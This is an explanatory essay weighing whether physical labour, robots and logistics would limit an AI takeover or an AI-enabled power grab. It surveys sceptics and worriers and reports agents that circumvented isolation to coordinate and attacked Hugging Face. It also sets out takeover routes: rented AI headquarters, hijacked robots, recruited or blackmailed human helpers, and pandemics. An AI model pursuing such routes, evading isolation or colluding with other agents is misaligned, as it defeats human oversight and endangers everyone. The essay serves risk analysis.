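# How far AI takeover and AI-enabled power grabs depend on physical presence

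## What physical presence means and why it matters to AI scenarios

Researchers and forecasters have written many scenarios in which AI systems, or a few people who command them, gain power over a country or the whole world. Much of the action takes place on computers, where the AI breaks into networks, persuades people in writing, moves money and designs new technology. Power over a territory also requires physical work. Goods have to reach shops, buildings need guards, police have to find and hold people, and power stations need repairs. Physical presence means having people or machines where this work happens. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much of it a takeover would need.

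An AI that can do any job a person could do from home with a computer and a telephone can read the instruments of a waterworks and work out which valve has to close. If the valve has a motor that takes commands over the network, the AI may also be able to close it. If the valve has a hand wheel, or its motor has burnt out, a person or a robot has to go there. Guarding the waterworks and arresting a saboteur also require a person or a robot to be physically present.

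In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, either suddenly or gradually. In AI-enabled power concentration, a person or a small group uses AI to gain or keep power that others can no longer check. A president who does this starts with ministries, barracks and a police force, while an AI acting for itself starts without them, though it may later gain the use of them.

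Neither term implies that anyone dies. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on in material comfort but have lost all meaningful influence over where civilization goes. Takeover is closest to disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live all over the world in very different circumstances, and a scenario has to explain why none of them would survive or adapt.

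Three more terms describe the physical side. Physical actuation means acting on matter, with a machine or a human body, rather than sending information. Local presence means having people or machines where something must be done, seen or guarded. Logistics means supplying, moving, repairing and replacing those people and machines. For example, a robot at a valve gives an AI local presence. Its spare battery, the mechanic who can fix it and the truck that brought it there are part of logistics, and scenarios mention them less often.

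How much an AI can do without sending anybody depends on how much of the machinery around it is connected to computers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, arranges AI systems by how tightly they are coupled to physical processes. At the loose end, the AI helps people design, analyse and decide, and people carry everything out. Further along, the AI "closes the loop" by sensing, acting and sensing the result. At the far end, the sensors and machinery of cities, power grids and factories all run under common protocols. A society near that end has fewer manual controls, so an AI could do more there without sending anybody.

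Intelligence does not supply any of this by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki write the effective power of an AI system as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c stands for cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for authority that others have delegated to the system, k for its coordination and coupling with other systems, and η for the surrounding institutions and controls. They give F no particular form and attach no numbers, so the formula works as a checklist and no more. Its use is to show that a very high c leaves most of the list open. To the common objection that "AI has no body" Sienicki and Sienicki reply that a body is only one channel of influence, alongside software interfaces, organisations and human operators. The reply is sound, but every one of those channels still has to end in a motor or a pair of hands if the outcome is a physical one.

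Physical steps also take time that thinking cannot remove. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models an agent that has to run experiments to reach its goal. In the physical scenarios, each experiment takes 100 units of time, about a hundred times as long as in the digital ones, and in one version each strategic chokepoint takes 500. A more intelligent agent wastes fewer experiments on noise, but waiting still accounts for most of the time. Both figures are assumptions, so the model illustrates the argument but cannot confirm it. According to the paper, the argument is weakest for digital routes such as breaking into networks or manipulating financial systems.

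### Four aims that need different amounts of work

"Taking over" covers at least four aims: destroying things or people, coercing people, governing them, and sustaining the machines the AI runs on. These aims require very different amounts of physical work.

Destruction requires the least physical presence. In a preface quoted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that a house takes several man-years to build and an hour to burn. An attacker has to reach the target only once, for a short time, and needs no cooperation from anyone there. That is true of a particular building or network, but destroying every human community is a far larger task, for the reasons Sienicki and Sienicki give in discussing extinction.

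In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by brute force from coercing someone into handing it over. "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration," he wrote. In his example from unarmed combat, a blow can disable a man, but to get him to jail a policeman uses a hold that hurts until the man walks. Coercion therefore saves labour, which in principle suits an AI that has few bodies at its disposal. But the victim has to know what the coercer wants, believe the threat, and believe that giving in will bring relief. The coercer also has to find out whether the victim complied, which for many tasks requires an instrument or an observer on the spot.

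Coercion from a distance can also be very strong without giving the coercer possession of territory or assets. Schelling wrote that during the Cold War nobody believed the Soviet Union could take Hawaii or Chicago, but nobody doubted that it might destroy people and buildings there. He thought the United States likewise could not conquer Russia and use its economic assets, except by threatening disaster to induce Russians to comply.

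Governing means getting decisions carried out every day. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout the territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed, as long as the victim is nearby. Subjects of historical empires were hard to reach once they were out of the ruler's sight. A modern state, by contrast, can tax income at source and enforce its will almost anywhere within a day.

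The two kinds of power vary separately. Mann's "imperial" states, such as Rome, had much despotic power and little infrastructural power, while modern democracies have the reverse. An AI or a small group that captured a government's chain of command would gain despotic power at once, but it would gain infrastructural power only to the extent that tax offices, police stations and utilities kept working for it. Mann suspected a trade-off between the two. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably lost some infrastructural power by being despotic, and neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

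The aim of sustaining is unique to AI. A human dictator can survive the loss of the power grid, but an AI runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and those parts depend on mines and chip factories. The AI depends on people for all of this until there is what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, calls self-sufficient AI, which could maintain itself and grow without any human labour. Until then, the aims of destroying and sustaining conflict, because the people an AI might want out of the way include those who repair its cooling pumps.

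### Three means of acting

An AI can bring about physical events through machines it controls, through human intermediaries, and through institutions that already obey.

The machines include robots and ordinary equipment that software can control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) names robotics, for instance in manufacturing and logistics, as one of the most common ways for AI to act on the physical world, and cyberattack as a less direct one. Its example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by compromising the system that controlled them. No one is known to have used AI to make it. Stuxnet is good evidence that code can break machinery without an attacker in the room, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could run a plant from afar for years while the staff try to get it back. In *Embodied AI* (2025), Perlo, Robey and colleagues noted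 that developers were only slowly pairing new AI models with robot hardware good enough to use them. They also warned that owners of such robots would depend less on human workers, which could concentrate power and perhaps even help a coup.

Human intermediaries are people who do physical work on an AI's behalf. The AI may have hired, persuaded or coerced them, or they may not know who they are working for. They bring hands, eyes and local knowledge, and they already live almost everywhere. They can also refuse, cheat, misunderstand or go to the police.

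An institution such as an army or an electricity company offers much more at once, because it already has staff, buildings, vehicles and habits of following orders. An AI could come to direct one because people delegated decisions to it, because it had more technical access than anyone had authorised, or because the officials in charge approved its proposals without checking them carefully. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) says, "Political power is not stored in a data centre." It argues that control of a state's critical computing is at most an enabling condition for a coup. The plotters would also need organised participation from institutions, coercive capacity and the removal of the sitting executive, all in the service of a human political project. Power concentration involves such a project by definition. It is less clear whether an AI takeover would need one, since an AI might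 use the institutions for ends that no human in them shares.

### Four questions for every scenario

Put together, the aims and the means give four questions that any scenario of takeover or power concentration should be able to answer:

- Who does the physical work?
- How many people or machines does it take, and where?
- Who directs them, and how does anyone check what they did?
- Who keeps the hardware running?

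A scenario assumes a friction away when its outcome requires a physical task but it doesn't specify how the task is done. This is a narrower fault than implausibility. A scenario in which an AI "secures" its data centres, with no further detail, has this fault. If the AI instead pays ten thousand guards to protect them, the means is specified, and readers can assess whether guards would take the money.

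By December 2026, the digital half of these scenarios had become much easier to believe. In July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The models' cyber safeguards were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was fighting back, the network was smaller than most corporate ones,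 and a setup error gave the models a head start. Even so, sceptics who doubted that AI could do the hacking now have to rest more of their case on the physical steps.

AI takeover scenarios tend to become less specific when they move from digital control to physical power. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) is an example. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, wrote that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In her sketch of the remaining steps, agents keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, recruit newer models and come to control the company's work. By then governments and militaries may depend entirely on these systems, "making it possible to seize hard power". A reader asked how that would happen, listing possibilities that ranged from a robot coup to people simply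 handing everything over. Cotra outlines a means, which is institutions' reliance on AI, but she doesn't specify which soldiers or machines would act, how many would be needed, or what would happen if some stopped following instructions. Her post was about the incident, so it didn't need to cover these details, but her 50% figure measures progress only through the digital part of a takeover.

### What human history can stand in for

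No government has yet faced an AI trying to take its territory, so the evidence has to come from the closest human cases. These are counterinsurgency (a government's or occupier's effort to defeat an armed movement that hides among the population), military occupation, and the remote administration of colonies, companies or aid projects. Together, they offer a long record of outsiders with better weapons, more money or faster communications who needed things done where they had few people of their own. Counterinsurgency provides evidence on how many people are needed, usually expressed as a force ratio of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. Occupations show who ends up doing the everyday work. Remote administration provides the best evidence on directing and checking people whom the manager never meets.

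Soldiers make a similar point about presence. One of the American naval strategist J. C. Wylie's basic assumptions was that "the man on the scene with the gun" finally decides a war. The Modern War Institute's *From Middle Earth to Ukraine* revisited this assumption about two and a half years into Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine, when cheap drones were all over the front. It still judged the first conflict without humans on the battlefield to be a long way off. That judgement was about armies of the time, and is little evidence of what robots may do later.

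The comparison with an occupying army could mislead in several ways, most obviously because an AI does not tire or need to be rotated out. Soldiers get tired and bored, and governments bring them home when voters lose patience. An AI's machines do wear out, however, and its human intermediaries get tired.

An AI might also coordinate far better than a colonial office did. The July incident gives this some support. Within days hundreds of agents were dividing up work, and METR estimates that a single agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own task to gain information for the rest. Yet much of this effort went into getting round a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented. The agents had inferred the check from a research paper and could not see whether it existed. Their coordination did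 not make up for a wrong belief about something out of view, which was a common problem for distant governors too.

Indifference to casualties could matter more than either. Schelling described how Jewish fighters in Palestine in the late 1940s could not expel the British by force but could cause enough pain and fear to influence their decision, and he saw the war in Algeria as a contest over who would first find the suffering unbearable. Weak movements have often won by making an occupier want to leave. That may not work against an AI that does not mourn its losses. Schelling noted in another context that a threat of pure damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". An AI that cared nothing for legitimacy could also threaten or kill where a human government would hold back. Such indifference removes a restraint on destruction, but to govern or keep its hardware running, the AI would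 still want frightened or hostile people to turn up and do skilled work properly. A small group using AI would feel its own losses much as earlier rulers did, so the historical record applies more directly to power concentration than to a takeover by AI alone.

In one respect, an AI without its own robot industry would be in a weaker position than Britain was in Palestine. Britain could lose Palestine and still keep its home country, where its factories and dockyards were out of the insurgents' reach. The AI would have no such home country, because its data centres and the power lines that feed them would be among the people it was trying to control.

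## The case that the physical world would stop an AI takeover

Many sceptics about AI takeover accept that AI will become extremely capable but doubt that intelligence will give it control of the physical world. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, came to this position over time. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) lists five reasons he once gave at Vox against a future ruled by machines, beginning with the claim that genuine intelligence takes more than computing power. Lee now thinks people should prepare for superhuman AI, and he bases his scepticism on the physical world instead. Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, similarly no longer believes that machine learning lacks the "special sauce" of human intelligence, but she still thinks that mastery of the physical world has to come from interacting with it.

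### Who holds the resources

Lee's central claim is that nobody can control the world without "manpower, infrastructure, natural resources", and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. He wrote in Understanding AI that few if any robots were agile enough to fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

Lee developed the point in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would take over the world and kill everyone, and they often compare the contest to chess, where computers have beaten the best humans for decades. Lee thinks the comparison is misleading because chess players start with equal forces and see the whole board, so a small edge in skill can decide the game. An AI that wanted to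 rule the world would start far behind governments and large companies, and like any general it would have to act without knowing everything its opponents were doing.

His historical example is the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped to build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped to break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge because enriching uranium and intercepting messages took resources that only governments could mobilise. This is good evidence that leaders can use people cleverer than themselves. It is weaker evidence about a struggle for power, because Turing wasn't trying to replace Churchill and, unlike an AI, couldn't be copied thousands of times.

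Lee's most concrete example is an AI that tries to raise an army with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. In most of the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. The factory's workers would figure out what they were making, and some would tell the government. To build on a deserted island, the AI would first need a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small hidden workshops could produce small arms, but Lee thinks winning a global war also takes heavy equipment, which needs larger plants.

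Lee admits that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't. His argument is still strong against an AI that has to build up its forces in secret, but it doesn't apply to one that people have armed. He agrees that people will be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turns against them. He proposes keeping AI away from the controls of weapons and key infrastructure, but concedes that people may lack the discipline to do it. His case therefore depends partly on governments and companies adopting that policy and sticking to it.

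A lack of knowledge could also hold an AI back. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could "crack the secrets of DNA" in under a week and go on to design living factories. Lee points out that their book also says nobody, however clever, can predict the specifics of evolution. If living things are that complex, even a very clever AI would have to build and test its designs, which is slow. A reader of Understanding AI objected that simulations could replace the tests. Lee answered that only a physical test shows whether a simulation has left out something important, and that a supplier might send a part that doesn't match its specifications. The reader replied that engineers build new designs of skyscraper without going through a series of failed prototypes. Engineers can do this because they have long experience of how steel and concrete behave, whereas an AI designing new forms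 of life would have much less to go on.

An AI that cannot act physically could try to persuade people to act for it. Lee doubts that it would be unusually good at this, because people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and meet face to face, and an AI "starts off with no friends". He would expect a company to notice and warn its employees if they began to get oddly specific questions from a stranger. His argument applies better to an AI that emails people as a stranger than to an assistant that employees already consult every day.

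Lee also expects people to have AI on their side. He thinks rival laboratories would match any leading model within months, so the best AI would face humans advised by the second-best. Those humans would need the AI advising them to be loyal to them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated with one another in something OpenAI had not asked them to do, which is a reason not to rely on copies of a model to restrain it.

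### Whether intelligence brings power

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, another review of the same book, published in Reason, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. That definition merges understanding with acting, and so builds power into the meaning of intelligence. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, had already examined the link between intelligence and power in more detail in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to what other people have discovered and built, and to the banks and communications that let strangers work together.

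On this view, an AI somewhat smarter than one person should not outperform a whole society. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. How much clever people can do also depends on whether others hire them, listen to them and trust them. An AI may have no property or legal rights, and its earnings may go to its owner. People who can't check its motives have a reason to give sensitive work to someone else.

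Grace finds little sign that intelligence overwhelms other advantages among humans. She cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". These comparisons cover only the human range, and a superintelligence might lie far outside it. Grace answers that the human range is already wide for some skills. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, which some estimates suggest is large compared with the gap between amateur play and random moves.

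Grace recognises that the amount of intelligence matters too. She thinks AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. She also guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating. Her essay appeared in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and the comparison with a lone genius fits less well now that companies run agents by the hundred. Her points about property, rights and trust hold up better, but they concern permissions that people can grant, and a company removes some of these obstacles when it gives an agent a budget and the authority to place orders. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

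### Slow adoption and slow construction

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is about how quickly people hand over such permissions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed the world but needed people to adopt them. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and the spread of those products through society, each of which has its own timescale. They expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind capability, because organisations and regulators set the pace. In slides on the same work, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products".

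Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (its ability to change its environment). People can limit power while letting capability grow. They argue that an AI will have to prove itself in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a tendency to grab resources should show up at that earlier stage. This screening works less well on a system that behaves well until it is trusted with important decisions.

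The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. According to oliviahelens, Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their account of how people and AI will divide up work to "superintelligent" AI, because they consider the usual concept of it incoherent. That limits their essay as an answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who are writing about exactly such systems. The essay is more persuasive about institutions. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly criticize forecasters who expect very advanced AI to dissolve human institutions.

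The neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the economist Ioana Marinescu argue in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* that physical capacity limits the economic gains from AI. They divide the economy into an intelligence part, which people can do remotely, and a physical part, which requires bodies and presence. Each part needs the other, so if physical capacity stays fixed, additional intelligence raises output by less and less until the gains level off. They compare this to baseball, where a batter with an infinitely clever brain still could not reach some balls. By their figures, the computing resources for AI double every six months, while a manufacturing project worth more than $100 million takes an average of 25.6 months to complete.

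How strict this limit is depends on how easily intelligence can substitute for physical work, which Körding and Marinescu say researchers should measure. One reader made the good objection that intelligence could also design robots and better ways to manufacture them, so that physical capacity would start to grow quickly too. Körding and Marinescu's argument shows what follows if physical capacity grows slowly, but the 25.6-month figure describes construction by today's methods and doesn't establish how long growth will stay slow.

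### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND, an American research organisation, studied the most extreme outcome, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025). Vermeer (2025) explained the work to general readers in the article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They set out to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, because a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. They examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

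The team expected that a nuclear war would be a cataclysm but would leave survivors, even if an AI somehow launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The RAND report considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the report said that deliberate design could probably bring the death rate closer to 100%. The AI's main obstacle would then be physically reaching communities that had isolated themselves. According to the report, this scenario would require generally capable robots to be widespread.

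Ordinary climate change would not be enough, since people could move, even to the poles. Much more potent greenhouse gases could leave them nowhere to go, but an AI would have to organise the production of these gases on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitors.

The team found that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but they did not rule it out. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling one scenario a "potential falsification" of the hypothesis, although AI's role in it was unclear. In the Scientific American essay, Vermeer lists four things an AI would need:

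- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to support it

The team concluded that an AI that lacked even one of these would fail, but that someone might plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps without meaning to. The AI would have to keep running after its human maintainers died, because the collapse of society would leave scattered survivors whom it would still have to kill after the power station staff were dead. Vermeer nevertheless opposes shutting down AI development because people greatly value its benefits. He recommends research on AI safety and measures that would also help against other dangers, such as cutting nuclear arsenals and monitoring for pandemics.

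### Control takes less than extinction

Critics of the RAND report replied that it addressed the wrong question, because an AI could take control without first causing extinction. People who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. They show enough strength to make resistance look pointless, as Germany did when it bombed Rotterdam in 1940 and the Netherlands surrendered. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. It might gain control with little force, by manipulating what people believe or by hiring them with stolen money. The critics also saw no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods RAND considered.

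They are right that the difficulty of killing everyone is a poor guide to the difficulty of taking control. An AI that wanted to rule would not need to aim for extinction and could keep its maintainers alive, so two of Vermeer's four requirements would not apply. The word "doom" can refer to either outcome. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who estimate its probability mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Other RAND researchers have considered loss of control directly. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) includes an "AGI coup" among eight scenarios, chosen for their potential impact rather than their likelihood.

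However, keeping control also takes effort, because people have to keep obeying and somebody has to find out when they stop. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was there to occupy their country, so the small number of deaths it took to make them surrender doesn't show that an AI would need little manpower.

The complaint about RAND's three methods shows only that the team did not prove its hypothesis, which covers every possible scenario. It doesn't make a takeover more likely, because nobody can work out how many people or machines an unknown method would require. Critics who want to show that an AI could gain control have to describe a method, which others can then examine as the RAND team examined its three.

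### What the sceptics have to assume

The physical world would stop a takeover only if humans keep doing the physical work, robots arrive slowly, and people either refuse to work for a hostile AI or notice it in time to stop it.

An AI's need for people to do physical work would not by itself prevent a takeover. In his debate with Cotra in Asterisk, Lee granted that an AI could in theory run a society through willing people who wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly as it told them. He thought this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost. But he doubted that people would put up with it, and hoped they wouldn't.

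The slow arrival of robots mostly gives people more time to prevent a takeover. Lee thinks AI is very unlikely to be able to sustain itself without humans within 20 years, but that it probably will be able to one day. Sceptics who expect the physical world to stop a takeover permanently are therefore relying on people to use that time, for instance by keeping AI away from weapons controls, as Lee proposes.

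Much of the case therefore depends on whether people would refuse or notice. Lee's secret weapons factory is the easiest example for the sceptics, because its purpose would arouse suspicion. But a company that openly made robots for hospitals and warehouses would get its permits, and its workers would have nothing to report. If an AI later misused those robots, people could stop it only if they noticed that it had aims of its own while they could still manage without it.

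## The case that an AI could act through people and existing machines

Many people who worry about AI takeover think a hostile AI could do without a body or a secret weapons factory, because the world already has billions of people who might work for it and many machines that take commands over a network. *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, an essay from a series on industrial growth, points out that people already run factories, drive cars and perform surgery remotely. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do people's intellectual work in general, could do the same with the right equipment at the other end. That seems right, but a remote surgeon still relies on nurses beside the patient, and a remotely run factory still needs someone on site to fix machines when they jam.

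### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the classic version of the argument, *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022). He used "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He set aside the AI systems' motives and assumed that AI systems everywhere were working together against humanity. Earlier writers had imagined a superintelligence that would invent overwhelming weapons or manipulate people with superhuman skill. Karnofsky thought that AI systems no cleverer than people could also win, because there would be so many of them.

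His count relies on the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing than running it. Drawing on a forecasting report by Cotra, he assumed that around 2036 a developer would use 10³⁰ arithmetical operations to train the first AI that could do anything a person can do from a computer. Each copy would then need 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing that went into training could therefore run the AI for

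10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number might soon reach billions.

One reader objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that anyone who could raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked. The two computing figures are rough guesses, but even if their ratio were a hundred times too high, there would still be three million copies. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It,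 Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, though GPT-5 was much less capable than the AI Karnofsky had in mind.

A more serious problem is that Karnofsky compares the copies with soldiers and workers, who can do physical work. Three hundred million copies would add a vast amount of thinking but no physical labour. Karnofsky responds by asking readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people on Earth should worry about them, and should worry about AI systems without bodies for the same reason.

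The comparison makes it easy to believe that such a population could steal, hack, earn money and recruit helpers, but it also makes the AI's position look safer than it is. People on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, whereas Karnofsky's AI systems would start out on computers their opponents own.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems first need a protected site, which he calls an "AI headquarters", because people who discovered the plot could otherwise attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers were. Human allies could buy or rent the site in their own names. The systems might win these allies by deceiving or threatening them, or by honestly promising to treat them well after taking over. The systems might instead hide their work inside a company's data centre or make a deal with a government. From their headquarters, they could earn money,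 do research and set up robots to make military equipment, until people hesitated to attack them, as people hesitate to attack many small countries today.

Karnofsky says who would do the early physical work, and his answer meets part of Lee's objection about the secret weapons factory, because a rented data centre looks like any other. He says much less about how an AI would get from that site to an army. Somebody would have to build and staff the arms factories, and Lee's point that the workers would work out what they were making applies again. More plausible is Karnofsky's suggestion that people might unwittingly manufacture robots that an AI could later take over.

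Karnofsky expected some warning signs, but noted that people can go quickly from peace to civil war once they see a chance of success. A reader replied that almost everybody would lose from an AI takeover, so people would have more reason to unite against it than they usually do in a civil war. Other readers asked why AI systems with different goals would cooperate. Karnofsky had no firm answer, but thought that if developers used very similar methods, their systems might have more in common with one another than with people. The attack on Hugging Face makes this easier to believe, although all of those agents came from one company.

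### Borrowing human infrastructure

Yudkowsky and Soares put less weight on the number of AI copies, because they doubt that one copy is comparable to one person. In their supplement, they guess that an AI could "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had developed something better. It could take over existing computers and industrial machines instead of inventing its own. It could then use existing robots to build better robot factories, and existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people. They add that humans started out naked on the savannah and built a technological civilisation. The comparison is imperfect, because the first humans already had hands and their food grew without a supply chain.

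AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes how Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to gain physical power. It would begin by paying or blackmailing individuals, then hack the systems that control infrastructure to gain leverage over people, and finally control complex machinery and robots. As evidence that an AI can get money, they cite a language model with an account on X that asked for funds to rent a server and received cryptocurrency donations that came to be worth more than $50 million. AI systems can also hire people for errands through a website, though The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes it as probably a joke. These examples show that some people will readily give money to an AI or work for it, but not that people would keep working for one that had begun to frighten them.

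The book also contains a story about an AI called Sable, which Kraus (2025) outlines and criticizes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. These factories, which nobody has yet built, finally free Sable from needing people, and it covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus points out that people could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it overcomes, for example with better security at AI companies and laboratories. He also finds it hard to believe that a plague could last for years without anyone suspecting an AI.

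### Robots that people have already bought

If people had bought enough ordinary robots, an AI could also use those to act physically, without needing a factory of its own. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for RAND, warn that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile person or AI. If many robots had the same security flaw, an attacker who found it could take over all of them. The paper's projections suggest that robots will vastly outnumber the soldiers and civilian officials of the US government. However, the total includes drones and autonomous vehicles, which can crash into things but can't do manual work such as replacing a pump. The worst scenarios require robots that can move around easily, handle objects skilfully and run an AGI on board.

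Vermeer and colleagues describe attacks on infrastructure and people, which they compare to an insurgency. In their examples, the robots do damage but never have to hold a city or run its services afterwards. Repairs would fall to people, and the paper raises the possibility that too few would know how to do them if robots had taken over that work. This weakens many sceptics' assumption that people could take such jobs back in an emergency.

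The paper suggests that manufacturers build robots for particular tasks, with no more strength or computing power than those tasks require. It also suggests that robots accept software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and that regulators ban AGI from the software that controls them. Vermeer and colleagues admit that most of these limits have an economic cost, since a robot that can do many jobs is both more useful and more dangerous. Lee's proposal to keep AI away from the controls of weapons and infrastructure would face the same commercial pressure.

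*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a complete takeover using robots in a single paragraph. A rogue AI hacks humanoid robots and uses them to spread biological weapons. Once people can no longer resist, it gradually rebuilds infrastructure under its own control, which can take far longer than a human lifetime. The paper calls this "only one simplified baseline" and says that other plans could be quicker and "rely less on robotics", but it doesn't describe them.

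An AI could wait a hundred years for a new chip factory only if its existing chips, or replacements for them, lasted that long. If the pandemic killed or disabled the people who run the power grid, robots would have to take over their work almost immediately, using whatever spare parts were in the warehouses. The AI would therefore need enough capable robots in the right places before it attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues described the humanoid robots of their time as rudimentary, so their scenario depends on robots improving greatly and selling in large numbers.

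### Killing people or ruling them

How much help an AI needs depends on its goal. Alexey Turchin, in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, argues that an AI without any robots could kill everyone and itself, or rule by enslaving people. Only an AI that aimed to rule a world without people would need machines that could keep going by themselves. Cotra said in Asterisk that self-sufficiency "seems like a requirement" for AI systems to carry out full human extinction, which gives less weight to the possibility of an AI that is willing to die in the attempt.

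An AI that only wanted to destroy would need the least help, but the usual explanation of why an AI would turn on people implies that it is unlikely to have this aim while it still depends on them. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI with almost any goal would resist being shut down, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps running. For the same reason, it should avoid killing the people who keep its power stations running. The exceptions are an AI whose goal is destruction, one that could achieve its goal before the electricity failed, and one that wrongly believed it could manage without people.

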